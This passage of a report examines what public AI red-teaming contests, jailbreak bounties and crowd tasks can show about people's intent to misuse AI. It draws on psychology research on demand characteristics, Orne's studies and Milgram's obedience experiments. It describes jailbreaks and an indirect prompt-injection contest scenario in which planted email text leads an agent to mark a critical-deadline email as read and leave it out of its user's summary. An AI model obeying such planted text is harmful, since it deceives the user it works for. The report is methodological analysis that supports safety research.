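# What public AI red-teaming events can and cannot show about people's intent to misuse AI

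## What public red-teaming events collect and what intent to misuse means

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and the companies that offer such models train them to refuse some requests. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, a model follows users and developers by default unless a request falls into a category that requires refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe (OpenAI, 2025). Many developers also use classifiers, separate AI systems that block traffic that looks dangerous. People can sometimes get around both safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give output its developer wants it to refuse.

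Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US armed forces used "red team" by the 1960s for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and that computer security later adopted the practice. The survey sorts AI red teams into handpicked experts, crowds, and other language models. A public red-teaming event is an organised exercise, in person or online, in which the red team is a crowd made up of members of the public or crowdworkers. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), organisers usually invite outsiders because they come across failures that experts would not think to look for, for instance across languages and cultures.

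### How the events run and what they keep

In a paid crowd task, a worker on an online job platform reads instructions, talks to the model, rates the outcome and is paid per batch. The records can be quite detailed. For Anthropic's 2022 task, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released the transcript of each attack with the worker's own rating of its success, an anonymous worker number and a short description of the planned attack (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022).

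A live contest adds rivals, a deadline and usually prizes; the best-known ones took place at the DEF CON hacker convention. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week online competition in which the organisers decided much of the task in advance. It had a $40,000 prize pool and 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, does an ordinary job and, while doing it, reads an email, file or web page that the contestant has partly written. The organisers also chose the harmful act that the contestant had to make the agent carry out. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gave its user.

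The platform recorded chats, in which a contestant tried something and saw the reply, separately from submissions, which the contestant put forward for judging. With duplicates removed, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks from 464 people. The successes come to 3.2% of the chats, or 12.8% of the submissions. So the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden output, is about four times as high if only submissions count as attempts than if every chat does.

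A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer of money for reports of flaws that meet published rules. The company receives a finished report, so most of the participant's failed attempts go unrecorded. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy requires reproducible steps and a working proof of concept, and it pays only the first person to report a given flaw. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty rules (2026) require attacks that hijack a victim's agent to work at least half the time.

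Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these programmes. Google does too, and SecurityWeek reports that it considers a reward programme the wrong format for content problems. Companies that pay for jailbreaks tend to do so through narrower schemes. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works consistently across many topics, and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. OpenAI (2026) pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its predefined biosafety challenge. The mix of harms in a company's bounty archive therefore mostly reflects its scope rules.

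Similar design choices appear across the field. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and rewards from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Some exercises accepted free-form reports, while others required a template. Of the harms such exercises find, they conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery."

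Published datasets narrow the record further, because they rarely contain everything that people typed. The benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) contains 210 attacks selected for how well they worked, about 0.1% of those collected in its contest.

### Three conclusions from one transcript

Many people rely on these records. Ganguli and colleagues used their workers' judgements to train a model that scores replies for harmfulness, and offered the data to others for building harm classifiers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) turned contest submissions into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and tested 19 models on it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, and the full data to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

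Most of these uses depend only on showing that a model can be made to do something. One success that others can reproduce is enough to show this, whether or not the person who achieved it intended to misuse the model.

Event data also help show how attackers work, including the disguises and phrasing they use and the number of tries they make, though participants have some advantages that real attackers lack. Contestants in the prompt-injection competition saw the whole conversation leading up to their planted text and knew the exact action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would first have to find these things out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks "rather than real-world attack frequencies". Time pressure also distorts both technique and topic. In the exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined,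 crowds working against the clock kept to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce.

The conclusion about who wants what, and how often, is the one that event data support least. A formal account of the attack success rate makes the reason plain. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of a probability that has no meaning until someone specifies three things: a success criterion *s*, a distribution *D* of harmful goals, and the conditions *C* under which the attacker works. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the quantity is

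α = the probability that the reply to an attack satisfies *s*, when the goal comes from *D* and the attacker works under *C*.

A claim about what people want from AI is a claim about *D*, which is an input to the success rate calculation. If organisers write ten scenarios about fraud and one about weapons, they have set *D* themselves, and the resulting success rates can't show how many people outside the contest want help with fraud. Open-ended tasks are better because workers pick their own topics, but they still do so under instructions, for pay, and with some thought to what is likely to work.

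*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes whether an AI system can be misused from whether it is being misused. The letters stand for plausibility, performance and observed use. To assess plausibility, researchers ask whether system X can do malicious use Y at all, and red-teaming is the most common method. To assess performance, they ask how well X does Y, including its cost, its reliability and its improvement over tools that a bad actor already has. Evidence of observed use, meaning that people apply X to Y in practice, comes from monitoring by AI providers, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases.

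A 2023 exercise illustrates the gap between plausibility and performance. MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the result spread widely among policymakers, although nobody had checked whether the chatbot did better than an ordinary search engine. Follow-up studies that made a comparison had less clear-cut results.

Goldstein and Sastry want to know three things about observed use: what the system is used for, who uses it and how often. They doubt that analysts can work these out by reasoning alone, since people tend to assume that an adversary would misuse a system as they themselves would. They cite US government analysts in the 1980s, who worried that public source code for encryption would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. A red-teamer who invents a malicious user's request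 could make the same mistake as those analysts.

Observed use is also an imperfect measure, because much misuse goes undetected and may differ systematically from the misuse that investigators see. The division still helps identify claims that go beyond the evidence. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, write that red-teaming challenges can bring out how malicious actors repurpose harmful output. That would be a finding about observed use, but an ordinary contest transcript includes no known malicious actor. They also propose field testing, in which evaluators watch people use a system normally over several sessions. This comes closer to observing actual use, at least for ordinary users.

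### One question, several askers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed. The same words could come from a contestant working through an organiser's list on which "chemical harm" is worth points, a curious user who has just read the warning on a bottle of bleach, a safety researcher comparing refusals across a dozen models, or a criminal planning to use the gas.

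Developers face this problem daily and settle it by policy. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, has the model assume good intent on this question. The policy seems to rest on the expectation that most people who ask are harmless. Anthropic takes the opposite approach in computer security. In describing the safeguards on its 2026 model Claude Fable 5, the company lists activities, such as developing exploits, that are part of security professionals' normal work, and notes that whether they are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing them and under what authorisation. Because it cannot yet limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy, it aims to block these activities for everyone.

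The criminal in the example has misuse intent, which means wanting an AI output in order to cause or further a real harm. The contestant has an elicitation goal, which means wanting the model to produce a forbidden output, whether for a prize, pay, curiosity, safety work or any other reason. The curious user may have neither, and will probably look the answer up elsewhere if the model declines. A criminal who rephrases a request after a refusal has both.

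People can also intend misuse without having any elicitation goal. Goldstein and Sastry imagine terrorists who use a language model to plan the logistics of an attack, such as its timing and location, and never ask it for a chemical recipe. Many such questions would look innocent individually, and the model would answer them. Participants in a contest to defeat refusals have no reason to ask these questions, so event data can omit real misuse as well as suggest misuse that isn't there.

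The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between elicitation goals and misuse intent. Ganguli and colleagues ran their automatic harmfulness score over the workers' descriptions of their planned attacks and said it measured the harmfulness of the red-teamer's "intent". In the terms defined here, it measures the content of an elicitation goal that the researchers had commissioned. Bounty rules make the distinction clearer. Anthropic's policy presumes good faith only in people who test its systems for the sole purpose of finding and reporting flaws, which formally bars misuse intent, but the reports would not show whether every participant privately complies.

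### Splitting the gap into parts

How far, then, does an event's picture of misuse lie from the real one? It helps to fix on something countable, say the share of a person's conversations with AI that ask for help with fraud. Let *S* be the average share among event participants while they are at the event (staged), *U* the average among the same people in their ordinary lives (unstaged), and *M* the average among real misusers, also unstaged. Records are imperfect on both sides, so the event archive gives *S* + *r*ₑ and the records of real misuse give *M* + *r*ₘ, where each *r* is the error that recording introduces. Then

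(*S* + *r*ₑ) − (*M* + *r*ₘ) = (*S* − *U*) + (*U* − *M*) + (*r*ₑ − *r*ₘ).

The gap between event data and data on real misuse is the sum of the staging effect, the selection effect, and the difference in what gets recorded. The staging effect is what participants do at the event minus what the same people do outside it. The selection effect is what participants do outside the event minus what real misusers do outside it.

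The equation is true by arithmetic, and it is useful for sorting explanations. Staging includes prizes, instructions, the knowledge that somebody will read the transcript, and the cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. OpenAI's biology bounty is a clear case of selection. Applicants must supply their name, affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a person planning an attack has good reason to stay away. Recording includes the rule that only the first of several duplicate reports earns money. That rule makes sense for a company that wants to fix flaws, but it discourages the repeated reports that could help show how common something is.

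The parts of the gap can have opposite signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of conversations at a contest ask for help with fraud, that the same contestants ask for it in 1% of their conversations at home, and that real misusers ask for it in 15% of theirs. With perfect records the gap is zero, but only because a staging effect of plus 14 points cancels a selection effect of minus 14. A change in the prize rules could make the contest rate differ from the rate among real misusers.

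The split is somewhat arbitrary. One could instead measure selection inside the event, by comparing contestants with real misusers who had been persuaded to enter, and the answer would differ if the setting affects misusers more or less than it affects everyone else. *U* is the larger practical difficulty, because organisers see what contestants type during the event but almost never what they type at home. A study that compares contest transcripts with confirmed cases of misuse can therefore measure the total gap but cannot divide it.

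## Why people act differently when they know they are in a study

Psychologists also study volunteers in artificial settings to learn how people behave elsewhere, and they have worried for more than a century that the setting may change the behavior. In 1908 A. H. Pierce complained of participants' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator" by reporting whatever the investigator hoped to find. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, later opened a paper with that remark, and the paper became the usual starting point for work on the problem.

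### Orne's pointless tasks

Orne wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To test this, he needed a task that people who weren't hypnotized would refuse or soon abandon. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he reports that he couldn't find one.

In one attempt, participants had to add up neighbouring numbers on sheets of random digits. Each sheet took 224 additions, and the stack held about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually, and left. After five and a half hours the participant was still working, and the experimenter gave up. Orne's team then tried to make the work more frustrating. After every sheet, participants had to pick up a card, and every card had the same instruction to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and go on to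 the next. People kept at this for hours too, with little sign of hostility. Afterwards they explained that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

Orne also asked acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do the experimenter a favour tended to ask "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically asked "Where?"

Orne acknowledged that this work was highly informal, and each group had only three or four people, so it can't show how common such compliance is. But it does show that what people do in a study may have little to do with what they want. The label "red-teaming" may well make odd requests seem acceptable, as the label "experiment" does. Someone whose friend asks them to get poisoning advice out of a chatbot will probably want to know why, while a crowdworker who has accepted a red-teaming task may only want to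 know how many attempts to make.

Orne argued that participants want to be a "good subject" because they share the researcher's hope that the study will be useful. They often asked at the end whether they had ruined the experiment. He thought they treat the session as a problem to solve, working out the study's purpose and then acting in a way that supports it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues they rely on, including rumours about the research, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the room and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change.

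Cues can affect people only if they notice them, so the same setting may influence different people differently. Orne gave the example of an experiment whose purpose is obvious to psychology students but not to enlisted soldiers. Similarly, people at a hacker convention and workers on a job platform could notice different cues in the same chat window.

Orne's interviews convinced him that participants' response was largely nonconscious, although in one of his hypnosis studies the effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. If he was right, red-teamers can't fully report how the setting affected them. They may also have reasons not to try. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which the participant hides having seen through the study and the experimenter avoids asking, because neither wants to throw the data away.

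The best-controlled example in Orne's paper concerns sensory deprivation studies, which cut people off from sights and sounds for hours to see how it affects them. Orne suspected that the safety precautions were producing some of the reported effects. He and Karl Scheibe had people sit for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, which deprived them of very little. One group had the trappings of a deprivation study, including a red panic button. The ten people in the control group had no button and were told they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, though only six of the differences passed even a lenient test of significance.

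At a red-teaming event, a content warning or a non-disclosure agreement, like the one for OpenAI's biology bounty, may lead participants to think the organiser expects something serious, and some of them may try to produce it.

### Four ways to take part

Other psychologists doubted that everyone in a study is trying to help. In a 1972 review, Weber and Cook discussed four roles participants might take: good, faithful, negativistic and apprehensive. Their review was about laboratory experiments, so what follows about red-teamers is extrapolation.

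Orne's "good participant" tries to help the researchers, so what they type in a red-teaming task depends on what they think the company wants. If they thought it wanted to find failures, they would type blatant requests that no judge could mistake for harmless ones, stick to the topics of the examples in the briefing, and keep trying after a refusal. If they gathered from the same briefing that the company wanted to show off a safe model, they might try a few feeble prompts and report that the safeguards held.

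A faithful participant follows the instructions and deliberately sets aside any suspicions about what the researcher is after. The term comes from Fillenbaum, who reported in 1966 that people he had deceived performed no differently from a control group on a learning task. A faithful red-teamer who is asked for five attempts in each of four harm categories will make five in each, even if one category bores them. The mix of topics in the records would then closely match the instructions.

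Negativistic participants try to spoil a study by acting at random or against what they think the hypothesis is. Red-teaming organisers ask for bad behaviour, so defiant participants might instead discuss harmless topics, enter nonsense, or find a working jailbreak and not report it. They might also look for text that makes the automatic judge record a success when the model has produced nothing harmful, although a contestant who only wants the prize has reason to do that too.

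The apprehensive participant worries about being judged. Milton Rosenberg called this evaluation apprehension. His 1969 definition, which Thomas quotes, describes "an active, anxiety-toned concern" to win the experimenter's approval or at least avoid giving grounds for disapproval. In Rosenberg's *Research on Evaluation Apprehension*, people suspect that a psychologist is assessing their mental health.

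Rosenberg (1965), in *When dissonance fails*, used evaluation apprehension to challenge a well-known finding that people paid a small sum to argue against their own opinion changed their minds more than people paid a large one. Supporters of dissonance theory argued that a small payment doesn't justify saying something one doesn't believe, so people ease the discomfort by coming to believe it. Rosenberg suspected instead that a large payment made students wonder whether the psychologist was testing if they could be bought, and that they kept their old opinion to look principled. He repeated the experiment but presented the paid essay and the opinion survey as unrelated studies. This time, students who were paid more changed their opinions more. Rosenberg took this as support for evaluation apprehension but wanted more direct tests of how it works.

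If he was right, a prize not only motivates people but also shapes what they think is being assessed. Apprehensive red-teamers would then adjust what they type. Those worried about their character would avoid child abuse and racial slurs, choose less shameful harms such as hacking, and wrap their requests in fiction or disclaimers. If they were worried about their skill instead, they would write elaborate technical prompts where a plain question would have worked. Concern about character matters more for estimates of misuse, since it could make an event under-represent the most shameful kinds, and the staging effect would then be negative for those topics.

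The evidence for the four roles is weaker than their frequent use suggests. *Assessment of the existence of the anxiety component in evaluation apprehension* reports an experiment in which 250 psychology students rated photographs. Students given instructions meant to arouse evaluation apprehension gave more positive ratings, as expected, but were no more anxious than the others. They seem to have learned from the instructions how to look good, without feeling the anxiety that was supposed to explain their ratings. In a 1981 review, *Positive Self-Presentation*, Christensen concluded that none of the four roles had conclusive support and that the wish to present oneself well could account for the findings on its own.

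In *The good-subject effect*, Nichols and Maner (2008) found some direct evidence that people try to be good participants. A confederate told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before they began. They tended to act in ways that confirmed it, but this depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter.

Christensen's single motive, wanting to look good, is simpler than four roles, but it can explain both obedience and defiance. It is therefore hard to predict behavior from it without knowing who is watching and what impresses them. An ingenious attack will probably impress people at a hacker convention. On a job platform, where the client can reject work, a full batch of clear attempts on the requested topics is more likely to impress. The four roles are still useful as a list of things to check for in a transcript, as long as nobody treats them as established types of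 people.

### What ecological validity means

Orne feared that demand characteristics would damage the ecological validity of experiments, by which he meant how well their results generalise outside the laboratory. He took the term "ecological validity" from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had used it for something much more precise. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues trace this change in meaning in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (2020).

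Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the environment that the cue indicates. For instance, distant hills tend to look hazy, so haze is a cue to distance. Its ecological validity is how strongly haze correlates with distance where the observer lives.

This older meaning happens to fit misuse detection rather well. A detector uses features of a conversation as cues to what the writer intends. Let *X* be 1 if a conversation contains some feature, such as a request for an untraceable poison, and 0 if not. Let *Y* be 1 if the writer has misuse intent and 0 if not. The ecological validity of the feature, in Brunswik's sense, is

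*r* = cov(*X*, *Y*) / (σ_*X* σ_*Y*),

the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. Now suppose that nobody at a contest intends any real harm. Then *Y* is 0 in every transcript, its standard deviation is 0, and *r* is undefined. More transcripts from the same contest won't help. A developer can get a number by labelling every contest attack as a case of misuse, but that number describes how well the feature picks out people with an elicitation goal.

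Brunswik used a separate term, representative design, for the problem that worried Orne. He held that a researcher should first specify the conditions the results are meant to apply to, then sample situations and tasks from them as carefully as psychologists sample people. Holleman and colleagues, following the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, argue that later writers confused representative design with ecological validity. "Ecological validity" then became a loose way to praise studies that resemble the "real world".

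Holleman and colleagues object that people who criticize experiments for low "ecological validity" rarely define the term, so they can make the criticism of almost any experiment. An exchange from 1899 illustrates the problem. Edward Thorndike had studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. Wesley Mills protested that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without identifying anything specific that made them unsuitable. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the context they care about. In their own field, which studies how people attend to one another, they would replace "real-world attention" with attention while baking a cake, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room.

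The same goes for "real-world misuse", which could mean a teenager faking nude pictures of a classmate, a gang writing fraudulent emails or a government's hackers looking for a way into a power company. A contest might resemble one of these fairly closely and the others hardly at all. This report uses "ecological validity" to mean how closely the situation and behaviour in a study match the ones someone wants to draw conclusions about, so it can't be assessed until that person specifies which ones they mean.

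Showing participants the same screen they would see outside a study doesn't guarantee that they will act the same way. According to a 2022 essay on the Brunswik Society's website, the debate over representative design will fade as more work moves onto screens, because researchers will be able to show participants exactly what people see on the job. Red-teaming platforms can already do this, but a contestant who faces the same model in the same kind of chat window as a criminal may still be there for a different reason.

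### A fraudster and a contestant

We can compare the target case, a fraudster who wants emails that will trick a particular bank's customers, with a contestant whose assigned harm is fraud.

A fraudster who asks a model for an email to a bank's customers needs it to fool them, and may then ask for a shorter version, the bank's usual tone, or a reply to a customer who has become suspicious. A contestant in a red-teaming event only needs an email that the judge will accept, and can stop as soon as the model produces one. If this is right, their transcripts should differ most after the first forbidden answer, but many contests give people no reason to continue past that point.

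A fraudster also chooses the target and probably knows things about it, whereas a contestant works from the organiser's scenario or makes something up. The fraudster can spend months seeing which emails get replies and adjusting, while a contest usually ends within a few weeks. A standing bug bounty comes closer to the fraudster's timescale.

Fear of being caught probably affects how people word their requests. A contestant and a real fraudster may both disguise a request to get it past the model's refusals, but only the fraudster has to worry about a company investigator reading the logs. The fraudster therefore has reason to spread the job over several accounts, split it into innocent-looking pieces and leave out real names. The contestant has permission and can be as blunt as the model's refusals allow, so contest data may make misuse look easier to spot than it is.

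Contestants in red-teaming events have a score and often an audience. They earn points for many small variations on a successful prompt, and can earn them for output more extreme than any crime would need. A fraudster who already has a usable email has little reason to look for a second way to get it. An audience encourages contestants to be witty and show off, but this differs less from real misuse, since some people who misuse AI also boast about it.

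### When the demand is the task

Orne's theory needs some changes before it applies to red-teaming. He wanted to study the effects of hypnosis or isolation, and his participants' eagerness to help made those effects harder to measure. The organiser of a red-teaming event wants that eagerness. A contestant who breaks a model because the instructions said to has done the job properly, and the flaw they found is real. Their compliance causes error only when somebody treats the transcript as evidence of what they wanted for their own reasons.

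Red-teaming instructions are also far more explicit than the cues Orne had in mind. He suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose of a study without making it obvious. When the purpose is too obvious, he thought, students try so hard to be honest that they may bias the results the other way. Red-teamers know exactly what the organiser wants, but they seem unlikely to hold back for this reason. Orne attributed the reversal to students' feeling that they owe science an honest report, and nobody takes a red-teamer's prompt as an honest report of the writer's wishes, because pretending to be a criminal is part of the assignment.

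Explicit instructions also remove much of the difference between good and faithful participants because they leave less to guess, though they usually leave something. Instructions to make the model "say something harmful" don't specify what counts as harmful, so people have to work that out from the examples, the scoring rules and what they know of the company. A worker who asks about bombs and hard drugs, but never about forging a reference for a flat, may be following what they think the organiser means by misuse. Orne's theory applies to these choices much as it did to his students. These choices also matter most to anyone who uses the recorded topics to describe what people want from AI.

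An ordinary red-teaming contest also has no comparison group, so its records alone don't show what the participants would have typed under other instructions. Orne's experiments mostly avoided this problem because he could give two groups the same four hours in the same room and vary the cues.

### In defence of artificial settings

Psychology experiments can be useful even when they are artificial. In *In defense of external invalidity* (1983), Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault a study for failing to generalise when the researcher never meant it to. Many experiments test whether a theory correctly predicts what will happen in the laboratory. Others show that something can occur, which may be worth knowing even if it rarely does. When a researcher does generalise, an artificial setting can sometimes strengthen the case.

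Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, distinguish between testing whether one thing causes another and estimating how common something is in a population. They hold that experiments are for testing causes, and that representative situations may help with population estimates but aren't necessary for causal tests. They argue that whether a result carries over depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions than on surface resemblance, which they call mundane realism. Much of their evidence comes from research on aggression. Giving a stranger an electric shock in a laboratory looks nothing like a bar fight, but the two may have similar causes if the person pressing the button means to hurt someone.

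These arguments fully support the conclusion that a model can be made to do something. One reproducible jailbreak is an existence proof of the kind Mook had in mind, even if the setting is artificial. His point about added strength also applies in some cases. If a novice can break a model in half an hour, an experienced criminal with a month can presumably do it too. This inference is weaker where the setting gave participants an advantage, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where contestants knew the exact action they had to trigger.

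Berkowitz and Donnerstein's defence covers only some conclusions about how attackers work. A model responds to the text it receives, regardless of why someone sent it. So if a contest shows that wrapping a request in a story gets it past a model's refusals, the same wording should generally work for a criminal who uses the same model with the same safeguards. The defence covers this causal claim, but it does not cover population estimates, such as how many criminals use stories this way.

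A claim about what people want from AI, and how often, is also a population estimate. The meaning of the act doesn't help justify such a claim. A laboratory shock looks unlike ordinary violence but may be meant in the same way, whereas a contest prompt can match a criminal's request word for word even though its writer means it as a move in a game. By Berkowitz and Donnerstein's standard, a difference in meaning is more serious than a difference in appearance. Orne similarly argued in a later chapter that researchers can't draw sensible conclusions from people's responses without knowing how those people understood the situation.

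If we apply Mook's argument to the contestants, an event shows only that ordinary people can write terrible requests when somebody invites them to. *Unjustified Generalization* explains why this finding is of limited use. Many experiments in social psychology show that *X* can cause *Y* under tightly controlled conditions, but their designs can't reveal how much of *Y* in ordinary life is due to *X*. The paper's example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. The more closely a study resembles the high-stakes tests it is supposed to represent, the smaller the effect appears to be.

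## Experiments on how a staged setting changes conduct

Orne's demonstrations of compliance used a harmless task, adding up random digits, so they don't show how people respond when a request looks dangerous or cruel, as red-teaming requests usually do. Researchers made such requests in several older experiments, and much of the argument about those experiments is over whether participants thought anyone would really get hurt.

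### Snakes and acid

In 1939 the psychologist Rowland reported that hypnotized people would reach for a rattlesnake and throw sulphuric acid at an assistant, and P. C. Young reported much the same in 1952. People who weren't hypnotized mostly refused, so both researchers attributed this to hypnosis. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, objected that the comparison was unfair because Rowland and Young had put strong pressure on the hypnotized participants but not the same pressure on the others.

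They repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney in 1960. Each participant sat at a box with a window and first took out a coin, a piece of chalk, a lizard and a harmless snake. The experimenter then asked the participant to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water, and finally to throw the acid in an assistant's face. Participants did not know that a sheet of glass had come down between them and the snake. The acid around the coin was real, but before the last request the experimenter swapped it for a harmless coloured liquid without their knowledge.

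| Group (six people in each) | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | What they attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotized | You will do this | Five attempted all three acts |
| Pretending to be hypnotized | You will do this | All six attempted all three |
| Awake, told they were a control group | You will do this | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
| Awake, treated like Rowland's controls | You will probably refuse | Three reached for the snake, and one attempted both acid tasks |
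| Awake, with no harmless objects first | Mixed, by mistake | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid, and a third went for the coin |

The people pretending to be hypnotized provide the best test. They had not responded to hypnosis, and an assistant had asked them to fool the hypnotist, who didn't know which participants were pretending and so couldn't treat them differently. Some of the pretenders threw the beaker along with the liquid. Evidently people didn't need to be hypnotized to do these things.

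The experimenter's expectations seem to have mattered a lot. The next day, he asked the five compliant hypnotized participants again while they were awake, in a way that made refusal acceptable. Only two would reach for the snake and throw the acid, and one other took out the coin. Orne and Evans concluded that the experimenter could practically decide the result in advance by conveying whether he expected compliance or refusal. They also tried the tasks informally on university colleagues, who all refused even the coin task and could not be persuaded. The colleagues weren't in an experiment, and they had a different relationship with the person asking.

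In interviews afterwards, nearly everyone who had complied said they had felt quite safe. They found the tasks unpleasant but assumed that responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. Some guessed that somebody had milked the snake of its venom or removed its fangs. Others doubted that the acid was real, even while they had a hand in it, and one thought the assistant was an illusion produced by mirrors.

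Each group had only six people, and Orne and Evans ran no significance tests. The experimenter also pressed harder than he had planned in the groups where he expected refusal, which may explain some of the compliance there. And people who have just thrown acid at someone have an obvious reason to say they knew it was safe. But a few cases are enough to support the main conclusion. If people who aren't hypnotized will do these things when an experimenter expects it, then the same acts under hypnosis don't show that hypnosis made anyone antisocial.

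Orne and Evans suspected that no laboratory experiment could settle the question about hypnosis, because participants treat whatever an experimenter asks for as legitimate. Red-teaming events have the same difficulty. A contestant who asks for a nerve agent recipe on the organiser's own platform presumably assumes that the organiser has made it safe to ask, and will usually be right, as the Sydney students mostly were. The request is therefore poor evidence that the contestant would make it if somebody might die as a result.

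### Whether Milgram's participants believed in the shocks

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale are the usual counterexample, since they seem to show people knowingly doing serious harm. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, told participants that they were helping with research on learning. He instructed them to punish another person's mistakes with electric shocks from a generator whose 30 switches ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The other person worked for Milgram and received no shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the last switch.

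Obedience in Milgram's experiments shows a willingness to hurt people only if the participants believed the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reexamined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which compared what participants said they believed with how far they went. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. If belief made no difference and each variation were like a coin toss, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about once in a hundred times.

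Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that the team used 656 questionnaires and that 56% of the participants had at some point refused to go on. This is consistent with the 26 out of 40, which came from one version of the experiment. Other versions made refusal easier, for example by adding two fellow "teachers" who defied the experimenter. Gina Perry told Dolan that people who believed the learner was in pain were about two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter.

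The direction of cause is hard to establish because participants reported their belief after the session, when they had a reason to distort it. Someone who had gone to the highest switch could feel better by saying they had suspected a trick all along, which would produce the same pattern even if doubt had not affected what they did. Dolan also mentions an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed, but they too gave this explanation afterward.

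In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject the idea that participants obeyed because they did not believe the shocks were real. They write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the set-up, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would become so visibly distressed over shocks they knew were fake. They count 20 replications around the world, some of which did not involve shocks. In one, participants followed orders to make discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed a test and lost their chance of the job.

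The two sides may disagree partly because they divide the participants differently. Perry and colleagues compare full believers with everyone else, so they count a person with a slight doubt as a sceptic. Most participants may have largely believed in the shocks, and small doubts may still have made it somewhat easier to continue. The participants' distress is good evidence against wholesale disbelief, though a person who thinks the shocks are probably fake may still find the screams hard to bear.

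Neither side of this dispute gives any reason to treat a red-teaming contestant's compliance as a sign of wanting the harm. Milgram needed a cover story to make people think they were doing harm, whereas red-teamers know that they are testing a model and that there is no victim. If Perry and colleagues are right, that knowledge should make people more willing to comply. If their critics are right, many people comply even when they believe the harm is real, so compliance would be common with or without that belief.

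*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to recordings of 136 sessions. For each shock, the participant was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed this procedure throughout. They always pressed the lever, but they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question aloud over the learner's screams. Participants who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

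Part of that difference may come from timing. Violations were rare early on and rose as the protests grew louder, and people who quit had fewer late sequences to count. The recordings also can't show whether people skipped steps from stress, forgetfulness or something else. Still, the obedient participants kept doing the one thing the experiment plainly required and neglected the rest of the story. A contestant may similarly produce the output that earns points and give little thought to the fictional criminal who is supposed to want it.

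### Somebody else's bank account

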